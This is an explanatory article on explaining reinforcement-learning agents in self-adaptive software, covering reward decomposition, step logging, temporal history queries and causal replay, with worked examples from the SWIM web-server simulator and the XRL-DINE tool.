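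Juozapaitis and colleagues saw something similar in a small grid world with gold, treasure, a monster and cliffs. They trained an agent with an earlier method, the Hybrid Reward Architecture, in which each sub-agent learns from its own best action. Standing directly below the treasure, the agent walked into a wall until the run ended. Its gold values were based on still being able to collect gold afterwards, which taking the treasure would have ruled out. The world was small enough for the researchers to calculate the correct channel values, and this agent's were far off. When they used their own rule instead, the error fell to nearly zero.

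Sarsa, an alternative that Russell and Zimdars used earlier, learns from the next action the agent actually takes, even if that action is random. All sub-agents then estimate values for the same future behaviour, but those values include the effects of exploration. Juozapaitis and colleagues object that the values misdescribe an agent that later runs without exploring, although Sarsa did about as well as their own rule in their two test environments. For an online agent that keeps exploring, Sarsa's values are arguably more accurate. The rule from Juozapaitis and colleagues is nevertheless more widely used. XRL-DINE uses it, *A Closer Look at Reward Decomposition for High-Level Robotic Explanations* (2023) applies it to robots, and the survey *Explainable AI for Next-Generation Wireless Physical Layer* (2026) covers it for wireless networks.

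Juozapaitis and colleagues proved that under their rule, each channel's values converge to the correct ones. The proof covers agents that store values in a table and keep trying every action in every state. It does not cover neural networks, so XRL-DINE's channel values are estimates without that guarantee. Laroche and colleagues' proof for a similar rule also requires every sub-agent to see the full state. A costs sub-agent that saw only the number of servers, for example, could not anticipate that the overall agent would add a server because responses are slow.

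Dividing the reward also makes training harder, since the networks have to learn several predictions instead of one. In tests by MacGlashan and colleagues on eight simulated control tasks, a simple version of the divided agent did significantly worse than the undivided one, partly because updates for different channels conflicted in a shared network. After two corrections to the training method, the divided agent matched the undivided one. A team that divides its agent should run the same comparison to check that the agent still manages the servers well.

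### What to record at each step

Most questions come after the decision, when an online agent may already have changed. The log should therefore hold, for each time step:

- The state, exactly as the agent received it.
- The action, including "no adaptation".
- The reward in each channel. A log of the total alone cannot show which goal suffered.
- The action-values for every action and channel at the moment of the decision. Running last night's state through today's network shows what the agent would prefer now, which may differ from what it preferred then.
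- Whether the action was exploratory, and the value of ε at the time.

It also helps to record which version of the reward function was in use. The log is small. With SWIM's twelve displayed variables, one action, three rewards, 15 action-values and an exploration flag, each step takes 32 numbers. The 62,000 steps that Feit and colleagues used for their measurements would take about two million numbers, or 16 megabytes at eight bytes each.

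Agents like XRL-DINE's have a replay memory, a store of past experience from which they draw random samples for training, but it cannot replace such a log because each entry contains only a state, an action, a reward and the next state. XRL-DINE therefore has the agent send its action-values to the explanation tool separately at every step. The exploration flag also needs its own field. Comparing the chosen action with the highest-valued one reveals most random choices, but it misses those that happen to pick the highest-valued action, which is a fifth of them when there are five actions.

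A log of rewards by channel can also reveal faults in the agent before anyone asks for an explanation. Juozapaitis and colleagues found large positive values in channels that could only give penalties, and traced them to the optimisation method used to train the networks. In SWIM, a positive action-value for costs would be the same kind of error.

MacGlashan and colleagues compared predicted with received rewards for an agent landing a simulated spacecraft. The prediction for the landing bonus went flat after touchdown because the simulator waited many steps before giving the bonus, and the agent could not tell from the state how long it had been waiting. Adding the time since the craft had stopped moving improved the prediction. Similarly, an agent that sees only that a server is booting cannot tell whether it will be ready in five seconds or fifty.

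### Predicting the next state

Action-values predict only reward, so a tool that needs the next state must have another source for it. XRL-DINE trains a separate neural network on the replay memory to predict the next state from a state and an action. At each time step, the tool can then predict a next state for each of the five actions and use the sub-agents to estimate its value. It uses the results to flag states from which every action seems to lead to a better state, or every action to a worse one.

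This model needs a lot of data before it is usable. Metzger and colleagues do not consider this a serious problem, because they want to explain the agent only after its behaviour has settled, when it has already collected a significant amount of data. This is reasonable for an engineer debugging a trained agent, but operators of a live system may have the most questions while the agent is still learning, when the model is least reliable.

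More data doesn't fix every error in the model. Once the agent has settled, it mostly takes the same action in a given state, so the replay memory contains few examples of the alternatives. The model is then likely to be least accurate for the actions the agent did not take, which are the ones people ask about. Comparing each prediction with the state that followed is an easy check, but it tests only the chosen actions. A network that outputs a single next state also cannot represent uncertainty about traffic, such as when requests may either double or stay level.

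The system itself can also change. Metzger and colleagues give the example of an operator replacing SWIM's physical machines with weaker, more energy-efficient ones, after which adding a server reduces latency by less. A model trained on stored transitions from the old machines then overestimates the reduction, and the agent's own values are wrong for the same reason. Someone has to notice the change and raise ε so that the agent tries its actions again. It makes sense to discard the older transitions at the same time.

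If engineers can reset a simulator to an arbitrary state, they can try any action from that state, which avoids the shortage of examples. Many simulators start only from the beginning of a run, and Gajcin and colleagues had to add the ability to reset to an arbitrary state to the bike-sharing simulator they used. A simulator can also be wrong, and a live service may not have one.

Another option is to predict future rewards directly, without predicting states. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Temporal Policy Decomposition* (2025) splits an action-value by time step as well as by channel. For Add Server, this could separate the immediate cost from the shorter waiting times that begin once the server boots. Feit and colleagues cite such delays as a reason XRL-DINE's explanations can be hard to interpret.

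### Which tools fit which agents

Everything so far assumes an agent that learns action-values. Some agents instead learn a policy directly, using a network that outputs a probability for each action. They have no action-values to divide, so XRL-DINE cannot explain their decisions. This limitation matters for adaptive systems because Metzger and colleagues point out that such an agent always chooses with some randomness, so it can adjust to changed machines without an engineer raising ε.

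Actor-critic agents train one network, the actor, to choose actions and another, the critic, to estimate their value. MacGlashan and colleagues give the critic one output per reward channel, update each output with its own reward, and use the sum of the outputs to improve the actor. This extends reward decomposition to many agents that learn a policy, though their experiments involved simulated spacecraft and robots rather than adaptive software. The channel values also explain a decision less directly, because they guide the actor's training but do not select the action.

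An engineer can still split the reward after an agent has been trained on a single one. In *TalkToAgent*, Kim, Chen and colleagues (2025) use a language model to rewrite the reward code so that it returns each part of the reward separately. A simulation then runs the trained agent forward from the state in question and adds up each part. They tested this on a simulated system of four connected water tanks, controlled by an actor-critic agent, and left agents that learn only action-values to future work.

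A split based on simulation estimates what would follow from an action, whereas one based on sub-agents shows what the agent had learned to expect when it chose the action. If the agent removed a server because it underestimated the effect on latency, the sub-agents' values would show the underestimate. The simulation would show slow responses but not why the agent removed the server. If the agent keeps learning, the simulation also needs a copy of the network saved at the time of the decision.

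Tools that treat the agent as a black box place the fewest requirements on how it is built. EARL, the Python library by Gajcin and colleagues, needs little more than the action the agent would take in any given state, so it works with any learning algorithm. It explains decisions by presenting changed situations, which do not separate the agent's reasons by goal. Three of its four methods need access to the simulator. The fourth needs only stored transitions, but 18% of the situations it generated were impossible, such as a station holding more bikes than it has room for.

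| Approach | Agents it fits | What it needs | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Split the reward before training (Juozapaitis and colleagues, XRL-DINE) | Agents that learn action-values | Rewards by channel from the start | Requires retraining an existing agent |
| Split the critic before training (MacGlashan and colleagues) | Actor-critic agents | Rewards by channel and a modified training method | Channel values only indirectly determine the action |
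| Split the reward afterwards (Kim and colleagues) | Any agent in principle; tested on an actor-critic agent | The reward code and a simulator | Does not show what the agent expected |
| Treat the agent as a black box (Gajcin and colleagues) | Any agent | A resettable simulator or many stored transitions | Does not divide reasons by goal |

Splitting the reward before training is the best default for a new system with several named goals and a short list of actions. It takes little effort at that stage and does not rule out the other methods later.

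### Badly chosen channels

Even correctly trained channels can't explain a decision if they make no sense to the reader. Feit and colleagues warn that explanations become hard to understand when channels depend directly on one another or lack a clear boundary. Conflict between channels is harmless, since the explanation should show the trade-off. Problems arise when a single cause affects several channels, or when a channel measures something other than its name suggests.

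SWIM's reward has mild cases of both problems. The penalty of 0.1 for each change applies in every channel, so the costs channel includes more than the price of servers, and the agent avoids a penalty in all three channels by doing nothing. A separate channel for the penalty would be cleaner. Revenue also rises with the number of requests, whatever the agent does, so high revenue at a busy hour may reflect traffic rather than a good decision.

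*Distributional Reward Decomposition for Reinforcement Learning* (2019) describes a stricter criterion from earlier work, that an agent should be able to earn each channel's reward without earning the others'. To test this, an engineer can train an agent on one channel alone and measure how much reward it collects in the rest. Few business goals would pass completely, but if the rewards in two channels always rise together, the channels should probably be merged.

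A channel can also outweigh the others. Juozapaitis and colleagues found this in their spacecraft-landing agent, whose reward included shaping rewards, extra points that guide learning towards the real goal. Near the ground, where avoiding a crash should have mattered most, the points for low speed and closeness to the landing pad almost entirely determined the agent's decisions. The agent landed well, so its performance did not reveal this imbalance.

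The weights alone do not show which channel dominates, because the channels use different scales. In SWIM, slowing from an instant response to a one-second wait lowers weighted satisfaction by 4 points. The revenue reward depends on the number of requests and the earnings from each, so even with half the weight it could be far larger or smaller than 4 points. A large action-value does not prove that a channel influences the decision either. If satisfaction has a value of 40 for every action, it has no effect on the choice.

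MacGlashan and colleagues measure a channel's influence by removing it and calculating how far the agent's preferred action would shift. Their formula is for continuous actions, such as how hard to fire an engine. With a short list of actions, an engineer can check whether the top choice changes. In the worked example, the agent prefers Decrease Dimmer. It would choose Add Server without costs and Remove Server without satisfaction, but removing revenue would not change its choice. If the same is true of revenue in nearly every logged state, the other channels are drowning it out, and the engineer should reconsider its weight.

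Sometimes a channel dominates only early in training. In MacGlashan and colleagues' experiments with a simulated walking robot, the penalty for falling at first outweighed the reward for moving forward, which can leave the robot standing still. They started the penalty's weight at 0.01 and raised it to 1 during training, and the robot made more progress early on. Similarly, a heavy penalty for slow responses could discourage an online agent from ever trying to run with fewer servers. However, if the weights change in a live system, action-values logged before and after the change are no longer directly comparable.

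## Answering why the system is in its present state

An operator who finds SWIM running on eight servers, with its optional content switched off, may want to know how it got there. The agent's current action-values don't explain this, because they estimate what will follow from the next action. The explanation is in the earlier steps. Some of the current state results from the agent's past actions and some from outside events, such as a rise in traffic. A change made a minute ago may also not have taken effect yet. Dazeley and colleagues therefore treat how an action affected the outcome as a separate question from why the agent chose it.

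### Tracing a state back through the log

With a log of states and actions, an engineer can trace a state in five steps:

1. Pick the variable that prompted the question, such as the number of servers or the response time, and find the step at which it moved.
2. List the agent's decisions around that step and mark the ones that changed the system. "No adaptation" changes nothing, and an illegal action, such as lowering a dimmer that is already at 0, presumably changes nothing either. Comparing the settings before and after is safer than trusting the action's name.
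3. List what changed outside the agent's control, including traffic and anything people did to the system.
4. Separate the agent's effect from the environment's. This is trivial for a setting that only the agent can change, but hard for response time, which depends on both.
5. For each possible cause, work out when its effect could first have appeared. Rule out causes that came too late, and search back at least as far as the longest known delay.

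A run of "no adaptation" decisions explains why a value stayed where it was, but not why it changed. An operator who asks why there are still only eight servers needs to hear about both the decisions to remove servers and the later decisions not to adapt.

In the user study by Metzger and colleagues, participants correctly completed 80% of the tasks about the system's state, the best result of the three groups. Those tasks mainly tested the second step above, so the result is weaker evidence that people can separate the agent's effect from the effect of traffic, or allow for delay.

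### The SWIM episode, step by step

The episode that Feit and colleagues published begins at time step 22,575 (step 1 in the table), just after the agent's behaviour had settled.

| Steps | Requests | Agent's changes | Rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–3 | Short peak at step 2, then a fall | Ten servers and a dimmer of 0.1 at step 1 | Satisfaction rises |
| 4–5 | Rising | Eight servers by step 5; dimmer lowered at step 4 | Satisfaction drops after step 3; costs improve |
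| 6 | Reach a higher level | Dimmer lowered again, to 0 by step 7 | Satisfaction recovers; revenue falls |
| 7–13 | Roughly steady | None (No Adaptation seven times) | All three channels gain slightly |
| 14 | Roughly steady | Add Server | |

Only the agent adds or removes servers here, so there are eight because it removed two and then left the number alone. The agent takes one action per step, so it must have ordered the first removal by step 3, before the lasting rise in requests between steps 4 and 6. Someone who compared only the beginning and the end would see more traffic and fewer servers, and might wrongly conclude that the agent removed servers in response to the traffic.

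The drop in user satisfaction is harder to explain. Feit and colleagues attribute it to the two missing servers, but requests began rising at almost the same time, and either change can slow responses. They attribute the recovery to the lower dimmer and a roughly stable request rate. Both would help, so this is plausible, but the log doesn't show how much each contributed.

Revenue can be calculated from its formula. More requests raise revenue, so the dimmer must have caused the fall. Suppose a response earns 3 with optional content and 1 without it (invented values). With the dimmer at 0.1, 100 requests earn 100 · (0.1 · 3 + 0.9 · 1) = 120. If requests then rise to 110 and the dimmer falls to 0, revenue is 110, whereas it would have been 132 with the dimmer still at 0.1. The extra traffic therefore added 12, and lowering the dimmer removed 22. The split depends somewhat on the order of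 the calculation: lowering the dimmer first reduces revenue by 20, and the extra traffic then adds 10.

The small gain in every channel from step 7 occurs because the agent stopped making changes and no longer incurred the penalty of 0.1 for each one. The web application's performance did not contribute to the gain. On the unweighted satisfaction scale, 0.1 is equivalent to cutting the response time by about a tenth of a second. An engineer who reads the reward curve as a measure of speed will look for an improvement that never happened, so it is better to trace the response time itself.

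How much of this to pass on depends on the reader. *Explainable Software for Cyber-Physical Systems (ES4CPS)* (Greenyer, Lochau and Vogel, 2019) gives the example of a navigation system that leaves the motorway because of an accident. The log of traffic messages explains the detour to an engineer, but most drivers need a symbol on the map. For SWIM, the engineer can use the whole timeline, while an operator might get two sentences: "The agent removed two servers and later turned off optional content. Pages slowed after the removals and recovered after the agent turned off the optional content." The second sentence uses "after" rather than "because" to avoid claiming that the agent's actions caused the changes.

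### How delays mislead

A new server takes time to boot, while the dimmer acts at once, so a reader can easily credit the wrong action. In the following invented example, each step lasts 20 seconds, a server takes 60 seconds to boot, and traffic rises until step 3.

| Step | Action | Response time | What is happening |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Add Server | 0.6 s | Server starts booting |
| 2 | No Adaptation | 0.7 s | Still booting |
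| 3 | Decrease Dimmer | 0.8 s | Still booting |
| 4 | No Adaptation | 0.4 s | Server ready, dimmer lower |

The added server could not reduce the waiting time until step 4, when its effect and the dimmer's arrived together. A reader who credits each change to the action just before it will wrongly conclude that adding the server made the pages slower and that the dimmer alone then halved the waiting time. An engineer who believed this might change the reward to favour the dimmer and give up revenue needlessly.

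It helps to mark both when the agent orders a change and when the change takes effect. XRL-DINE's dashboard shows whether a server is booting, and therefore when the delay ends. Some of its other variables introduce further delays. For example, the moving average of request arrivals keeps rising for a while after traffic levels off.

Event graphs show the delays between events. *From a Series of (Un)fortunate Events to Global Explainability* (Parra-Ullauri, García-Domínguez and Bencomo, 2021) uses them to summarise how an adaptive system behaves over a whole run. Each node is an event, and each arrow between two events can carry a condition and a time delay. For SWIM, one arrow might run from "Add Server" to "server ready" with a delay of 60 seconds, and another from "server ready" to "response time falls" on condition that traffic is steady.

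Metzger and colleagues instead suggest extending XRL-DINE with RUDDER, though they have not built this extension. RUDDER learns to predict the total reward and moves delayed rewards back to the steps that led to them. Part of the later gain in satisfaction would then appear at the step where the agent added the server.

### Storing a history that people can query

Reading 14 steps by eye is easy, but a live system soon produces tens of thousands. Garcia Dominguez, Bencomo and colleagues argue in *Towards History-Aware Self-Adaptation with Explanation Capabilities* that an adaptive system needs access to its own history to explain its present state. Their group uses a temporal graph database, which stores things as nodes and the relationships between them as edges, and keeps every earlier version of both. An ordinary time series can show that response times rose at noon, but a temporal graph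 can also link the decision made at noon to the measurements behind it, the actions available and the value the agent gave each action.

The software saves only the parts of the graph that changed, to keep the database small. It also keeps a history for each type. According to *Temporal queries*, part of the documentation for Eclipse Hawk, the tool the group uses, a type gets a new version whenever an instance of it is created or destroyed. If an engineer modelled SWIM's servers as instances of a type called Server, the versions of that type would mark every addition and removal.

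People retrieve this history with a query language. *Querying and annotating model histories with time-aware patterns* extends an existing query language with commands for moving through the versions of an element and for testing statements about time, such as whether a condition was always or never true. An engineer could request every version in which the number of servers changed, together with the agent's action and the request rate at that moment. This query would carry out most of the first three steps of the procedure.

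Parra-Ullauri, García-Domínguez and colleagues tried the approach on a simulated network that protects data by copying it to several servers (*Temporal Models for History-Aware Explainability*). The system switches between a layout that saves energy and one that is more reliable. Because it plans ahead, users may see it make a decision that makes things worse at first. The researchers wrote a query for such decisions and found 29 in a run of 2,000 time steps. At step 719, for example, the system chose the energy-saving layout, and its estimated probability of meeting the reliability goal fell from 0.852 to 0.841, then rose to 0.935 and 0.943.

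They present these cases as evidence of foresight, but the query only looks for a value that is below its target, dips, and then rises above where it started. It doesn't check what would have happened with the other layout, so a chance fluctuation could also produce a match.

Running the query after every step lengthened the simulation from 37.5 to 43.5 minutes, because each query searched the whole history again. The time fell to 38.4 minutes when the software marked interesting moments as they occurred, so that the query could go directly to them.

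### ETeMoX and the flying base stations

A reinforcement learning agent can produce more history than is practical to keep. Parra-Ullauri, García-Domínguez and colleagues (2021), in *Event-driven temporal models for explanations*, therefore put a filter in front of the database. Their tool, ETeMoX, has four parts:

- A translator converts the agent's log into a common format.
- A filter examines each record as it arrives and passes on those that match a pattern written by the developer.
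- The temporal model stores these records as versions of a graph.
- An explainer runs queries and presents the results as text, tables or plots.

ETeMoX needs only a log of states, actions, rewards and action-values, so it doesn't depend on a particular learning algorithm. The researchers tested it on simulated drones that carry mobile phone transmitters and learn where to hover to connect as many people as possible. Two drones served 1,050 users over ten runs of 2,000 steps. The team trained them with Q-learning, with Sarsa and with a deep Q-network (DQN), which estimates action-values with a neural network instead of storing them in a table.

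The full history contained 40,000 versions and took up 126 to 162 megabytes. Querying it for the average number of connected users in each run took about 43 seconds. Keeping only every tenth step cut the query time to under five seconds, with no statistically significant difference in the averages, but keeping only every 500th step distorted them.

Sampling a log works better for computing averages than for explaining the present state. In the SWIM episode, a log of every tenth step might contain steps 1 and 11. An engineer could see from it that the number of servers and the dimmer value had fallen, but not which fell first, or that satisfaction had dropped and recovered in between. A filter that keeps every step on which a setting changes, plus a few steps on either side, would preserve the sequence while keeping the log small.

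The most ambitious query looked for handovers, in which a user moves from one drone to the other within three steps. The developers expected few handovers if the drones were cooperating well. The query found 1,784 under Q-learning, 590 under Sarsa and 82,176 under DQN, and took more than two hours on the DQN history. These counts depend on the signal threshold and the three-step window, which the researchers set with the developers' advice. The researchers acknowledge that a different window would have given different results. Only the developers of this one system checked the explanations.

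DQN's high handover count is a useful warning sign, since DQN also connected the fewest users. Parra-Ullauri and colleagues also say that Q-learning performed best because it had fewer handovers than the other two algorithms, but by their own counts Sarsa had about a third as many as Q-learning. A query can find a pattern that accompanies poor performance in one case without identifying the cause.

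### Provenance graphs

Provenance is the record of where a piece of data came from. According to Parra-Ullauri and colleagues, Reynolds and colleagues (2020) use a provenance graph that links each change in the system's model of itself to the thing affected, the activity that changed it, and whoever or whatever carried out that activity. For SWIM, the graph would link the current pool of eight servers to the earlier pool of nine through a "Remove Server" activity, and link that activity to the version of the learned policy that triggered it. If an operator had removed the server by hand, the graph would link the activity to that operator instead.

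Responsibility matters when people and software share control. Parra-Ullauri, García-Domínguez and colleagues later added a similar field to their temporal graphs, in *History-Aware Explanations*, to record whether the system or a human made each decision. Provenance graphs can also cover activities other than the agent's decisions, such as maintenance. Provenance graphs are easiest to add to software that already keeps a model of itself, whereas the temporal graphs can start from existing logs. Metzger and colleagues point out that provenance graphs soon become too complex to read without a query language, and that research on them does not consider reinforcement learning.

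A provenance graph works well for settings that an activity changes directly, such as the dimmer. It helps less with response time, which nothing sets directly. The graph can show which program recorded a slow response, but the slowness comes from traffic, servers and optional content together.

### Sequence or cause

All of these tools can show what happened and in what order. That is nearly a causal answer for the number of servers, because removing a server reduces the number by definition, but it isn't for satisfaction. Beyer and colleagues note that data-driven methods typically capture only correlations. Event graphs can hide this limitation. An arrow in a graph that software assembles from a log may mean only that one event tended to follow another, whereas each arrow in a graph that an engineer draws to build a simulation is a rule that makes the next event happen.

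A causal answer has to say what would have happened without the supposed cause. *Beyond Temporal Proximity* (2026), which is about giving earlier events credit for later rewards, uses this as a test: does removing or weakening an event make the outcome less expected? The method has a large AI model judge the answer. With SWIM, an engineer can run the experiment instead, because the simulator can replay the same traffic:

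1. Restore the state just before the first removal, along with the copy of the agent's network from that time.
2. Replace both removals with No Adaptation and keep every other action as it was. The difference in response time is the effect of the removals themselves.
3. Run the episode again from the same point, but let the agent choose freely after the first replaced removal. It may now leave the dimmer alone, so this run shows what the removal led to, including the agent's own later reactions.
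4. Restore the original actions and hold the traffic steady, to see how much of the drop in satisfaction came from the rise in requests.

Removing one possible cause at a time can miss real causes. If the extra traffic and the missing servers were each enough to slow the pages, the pages would stay slow with either one removed, and the test would wrongly rule out both. Replaying the history with both removed, or with each gradually reduced, would reveal the error. The temporal graph database that Parra-Ullauri and colleagues use can store such replays as branches alongside the real history. Finding a different past in which the agent would have acted differently requires a separate search.

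Engineers cannot replay a live service's traffic, but if the agent still explores, they can use its random actions as small experiments. These actions do not depend on the traffic at that moment, so comparing the outcomes of randomly adding a server with those of randomly doing nothing gives a fair estimate of the average effect. The log must flag which actions were chosen at random. ETeMoX instead infers exploration from the action-values, which misses some random choices and so biases the comparison. Data is also scarce, since with ε at 0.05 and five actions, 1,000 steps contain only about ten random uses of each action. The average effect also does little to explain what happened on one particular evening.

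People also want to know how causes connect. *Distal Explanations for Model-free Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2020) reports a study of how people explain an agent's behaviour. Causality and time were notable themes, including chains in which one action makes a later one possible. In SWIM, adding a server can make it possible to turn optional content back on several steps later. An operator who asks why the content has returned should hear about the server as well as the dimmer, even though the dimmer changed last.

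## Answering why the agent chose this action and not another

At step 13 of the SWIM episode, the agent made no change to the system. It added a server one step later, and the log of states and actions doesn't show why it waited. To find out, an engineer can compare the rewards the agent expected from waiting and from adding a server, one reward channel at a time. Checking the exploration flag first is useful because the comparison can't explain a randomly chosen action.

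### Comparing two actions

This invented example covers three of SWIM's five actions. The action-values already include the weights.

| Action | User satisfaction | Revenue | Costs | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No Adaptation | 6.0 | 2.0 | −3.0 | 5.0 |
| Add Server | 5.6 | 2.5 | −3.4 | 4.7 |
| Remove Server | 4.0 | 1.8 | −2.7 | 3.1 |

The agent chooses No Adaptation because that action has the highest sum. Subtracting the values for Add Server from those for No Adaptation shows why the agent didn't add a server. No Adaptation is better by 0.4 for satisfaction and 0.4 for costs, but worse by 0.5 for revenue, so its sum is 0.3 higher. Juozapaitis and colleagues call such a list of differences a reward difference explanation.

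The reasons for an action depend on which alternative it is compared with. Compared with Remove Server, doing nothing is better by 2.0 for satisfaction and by 0.2 for revenue, but worse by 0.3 for costs. Saving money is therefore part of the reason the agent did nothing instead of adding a server, but it doesn't explain why the agent didn't remove one.

People who ask why an agent chose an action often don't name the alternative they have in mind, so an explanation tool needs a default alternative. *Interactive Explanations* (Arzate Cruz and Igarashi, 2021) describes a tool for questioning a program that plays a clone of Super Mario Bros. The tool answers a "why" question by comparing the chosen action with the second-best one. For a "why not" question, the user picks the alternative from a menu. SWIM has only five actions, so a tool for it could easily offer a similar menu.

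The table shows lower satisfaction for Add Server, even though an extra server should make pages faster. SWIM's penalty of 0.1 for every change could account for this. The satisfaction channel has a weight of 4, so if the weights also multiply the penalty, any change lowers satisfaction by 0.4 points, which is the whole difference in the table. "Better for user satisfaction" would then describe the penalty, not anything users notice. An engineer should rule this out before passing the explanation to an operator.

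### Absolute and relative dominance

XRL-DINE displays all the actions side by side, with a stacked bar for each action and a colour for each channel. Metzger and colleagues call this display Reward Channel Dominance. It comes in two versions. Absolute dominance is each sub-agent's action-value, Q_c(s, a), as it stands. Relative dominance subtracts the value of that sub-agent's worst action:

relative dominance = Q_c(s, a) − lowest Q_c(s, a′) over all actions a′

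In the example, the worst values are 4.0 for satisfaction, 1.8 for revenue and −3.4 for costs.

| Action | User satisfaction | Revenue | Costs | Relative total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No Adaptation | 2.0 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 2.6 |
| Add Server | 1.6 | 0.7 | 0.0 | 2.3 |
| Remove Server | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.7 | 0.7 |

The subtraction makes small differences visible. On Feit and colleagues' dashboard for step 13, the scale for absolute values runs from −20 to 40, and the scale for relative values runs from 0 to 3. Within a channel, the subtraction takes the same amount from every action's value, so the gaps between actions don't change, and No Adaptation is still 0.3 higher than Add Server.

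Relative values don't show how well the agent predicts things will go overall. Satisfaction values of 40, 39 and 38 give the same relative values as −18, −19 and −20, but an operator would want to know that the agent predicts poor service whichever action it takes. XRL-DINE therefore shows both absolute and relative values.

The relative bars are also easy to misread because they compare each action with the worst one in the channel rather than the alternative someone asked about. For No Adaptation, the satisfaction bar is five times as tall as the costs bar, yet the two channels contribute equally to its lead over Add Server. A single very bad action makes the bars more misleading. If removing a server had a satisfaction value of −4.0 instead of 4.0, the satisfaction bars for the other two actions would grow to 10.0 and 9.6, but the choice between them would be as close as before.

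The tall satisfaction bar at step 13 doesn't by itself show that the choice was strongly biased, since part of its height may reflect how bad some third action would be. Feit and colleagues, however, take it as a sign of strong bias. Ratios between bars are no more reliable. In the example, Remove Server's relative total is 27% of No Adaptation's, but its absolute total is 62% of No Adaptation's.

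### The smallest sufficient set of reasons

A full list of differences is manageable with three channels, but not with twenty. Juozapaitis and colleagues therefore define a minimal sufficient explanation, the shortest list of advantages that still justifies the choice. An engineer can compute it as follows:

1. For each channel, subtract the alternative's action-value from the chosen action's.
2. Add up the sizes of the negative differences. This is the chosen action's total disadvantage, d.
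3. Starting with the largest, add positive differences until their sum exceeds d. These channels are the sufficient reasons.
4. Take the sum of these reasons without the smallest one. Then find the fewest negative differences whose combined size exceeds that amount. They show why every reason on the list is necessary.

Compared with Add Server, doing nothing is worse by 0.5 on revenue but better by 0.4 on satisfaction and by 0.4 on costs. Neither advantage alone outweighs the revenue disadvantage, but together they come to 0.8, so they are sufficient reasons only in combination. Revenue is the disadvantage that makes both necessary. The explanation for an operator could read: "Adding a server would be better for revenue. Doing nothing is better for satisfaction and costs, and it takes both to outweigh the revenue advantage."

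Compared with Remove Server, the chosen action gains 2.0 on satisfaction, which outweighs the 0.3 it loses on costs. The explanation includes only satisfaction, not the small gain in revenue. If the chosen action is better in every channel, there is no loss to outweigh, and both lists are empty.

*Explaining Deep Adaptive Programs via Reward Decomposition*, by Erwig, Fern and colleagues, applies reward decomposition to adaptive programs, in which developers mark the choices they are unsure about and leave them to reinforcement learning. The test program collected fruit on a grid while avoiding lightning, and had nine types of reward. In one state it moved right rather than up. Four reward types counted against moving right, by a total of 0.20. Its three largest advantages added up to 0.22, so those three were enough to outweigh the disadvantages and explain the choice. Across all pairs of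 actions, a single reward type was enough in the vast majority of cases.

Minimal sufficient explanations are less useful for SWIM, because with three channels the list can never contain more than two advantages. Feit and colleagues mention them only as an option for systems with more actions and channels. Their brief description of the calculation differs from the one above, in that it adds up the chosen action's own values until they exceed the alternative's total. Taken literally, this would stop at satisfaction in the worked example, because 6.0 is already more than 4.7. The explanation would then omit costs, so the calculation has to use the differences between the two actions' values instead.

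Small errors in the estimated values can also change a short explanation. If the satisfaction value for No Adaptation were 6.11 instead of 6.0, satisfaction alone would outweigh revenue, and costs would drop off the list. A neural network's estimate could easily be wrong by that much. One precaution is to repeat the calculation with copies of the network saved at nearby points in training. If the list keeps changing, it is better to show all the differences.

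### The decision at step 13

The published decision follows the same pattern as the worked example. The agent chose No Adaptation, with Add Server close behind and Remove Server well below. The revenue sub-agent had favoured adding servers since step 2, and the costs sub-agent favoured removing one. Satisfaction contributed most to the relative total for No Adaptation, but according to Feit and colleagues it would not have put that action ahead of Add Server without the small contribution from costs.

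An engineer could easily miss on the dashboard that costs decided the choice, because costs has a short bar and the lowest weight of the three goals. An engineer who looked only at the tallest bar would conclude that the agent was protecting response times, and might adjust the wrong part of the reward function.

The differences also indicate roughly how large an adjustment would be needed. In the worked example, the agent would add a server if the weight on revenue rose by more than 60%, or if the weight on costs fell by more than three quarters. These figures hold only for the current policy.

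The revenue sub-agent's preference for adding a server makes sense, since more servers would let the agent turn optional content back on. An engineer who thinks the agent should have added a server sooner can see that it already ranks this action second, which is a different problem from never having learned the effect of adding servers.

### What the "Uncertain Action" flag detects

XRL-DINE also marks decisions that may deserve a closer look. Despite its name, the "Uncertain Action" mark mostly detects something other than how uncertain the agent was.

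The idea comes from *Interestingness Elements for Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2019), which measures how evenly an agent spreads its choices in a given state. If pᵢ is the share of visits on which the agent took action i, and N is the number of actions, then:

evenness = −Σ pᵢ · ln pᵢ / ln N

Evenness ranges from 0, when the agent always takes the same action, to 1, when it takes every action equally often. High evenness counts as uncertainty and can point to situations where the agent needs more training or should ask a person for help.

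This doesn't work well for an agent like SWIM's. After training, such an agent nearly always takes the highest-valued action, however narrow its lead, so every decision would look certain. Feit and colleagues therefore apply the formula to normalised action-values, an option that *Interestingness Elements for Explainable Reinforcement Learning* had already mentioned. They do this separately for each channel, and XRL-DINE flags a decision when at least one channel meets both of these conditions:

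- Its action-values are unequal enough to exceed a threshold, ρ. The user study used 0.3, and a lower threshold produces more flags.
- The overall agent overruled its sub-agent by choosing an action other than the one with the highest value in that channel.

For the worked example, we assume that normalising means dividing each relative value by the channel's total, and that inequality is 1 minus evenness. Revenue's relative values of 0.2, 0.7 and 0 then become shares of 22%, 78% and 0%, which gives an inequality of 0.52, compared with 0.40 for costs and 0.37 for satisfaction. All three exceed 0.3, but the satisfaction sub-agent's highest-valued action is also the final choice. Only revenue and costs therefore trigger the flag, with Add Server as the alternative for revenue and Remove Server for costs.

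If the satisfaction value of No Adaptation rises from 6.0 to 9.0, its lead over Add Server grows from 0.3 to 3.3, and the decision is no longer close. The revenue and cost values haven't changed, so both channels still raise the flag. A close decision can also go unflagged. If every sub-agent prefers No Adaptation but Add Server trails by only 0.01 in each channel, no flag appears because the overall agent hasn't overruled any sub-agent.

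The flag thus detects disagreement between goals more than doubt about the choice. The normalisation used here divides by the channel's total, which removes the size of the differences, so a channel with almost no effect on the sum can trigger the flag as easily as one that nearly changed the outcome.

The flag's name has changed since the tool first appeared. In their 2022 paper, Feit and colleagues called it "Important Interaction" (replacing "certain action") because a large spread in a channel's values means the choice matters a great deal for that goal. In their user study, Metzger and colleagues call essentially the same calculation "Uncertain Action". A strong preference in one channel, once treated almost as a sign of certainty, thus became part of the definition of uncertainty.

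The new name could mislead operators. An operator who sees "uncertain" beside a decision with a lead of 3.3 may override it, believing that the agent could just as well have chosen another action. Operators may also approve a near-tie without checking it because it has no flag. "Goal conflict" would be a better label.

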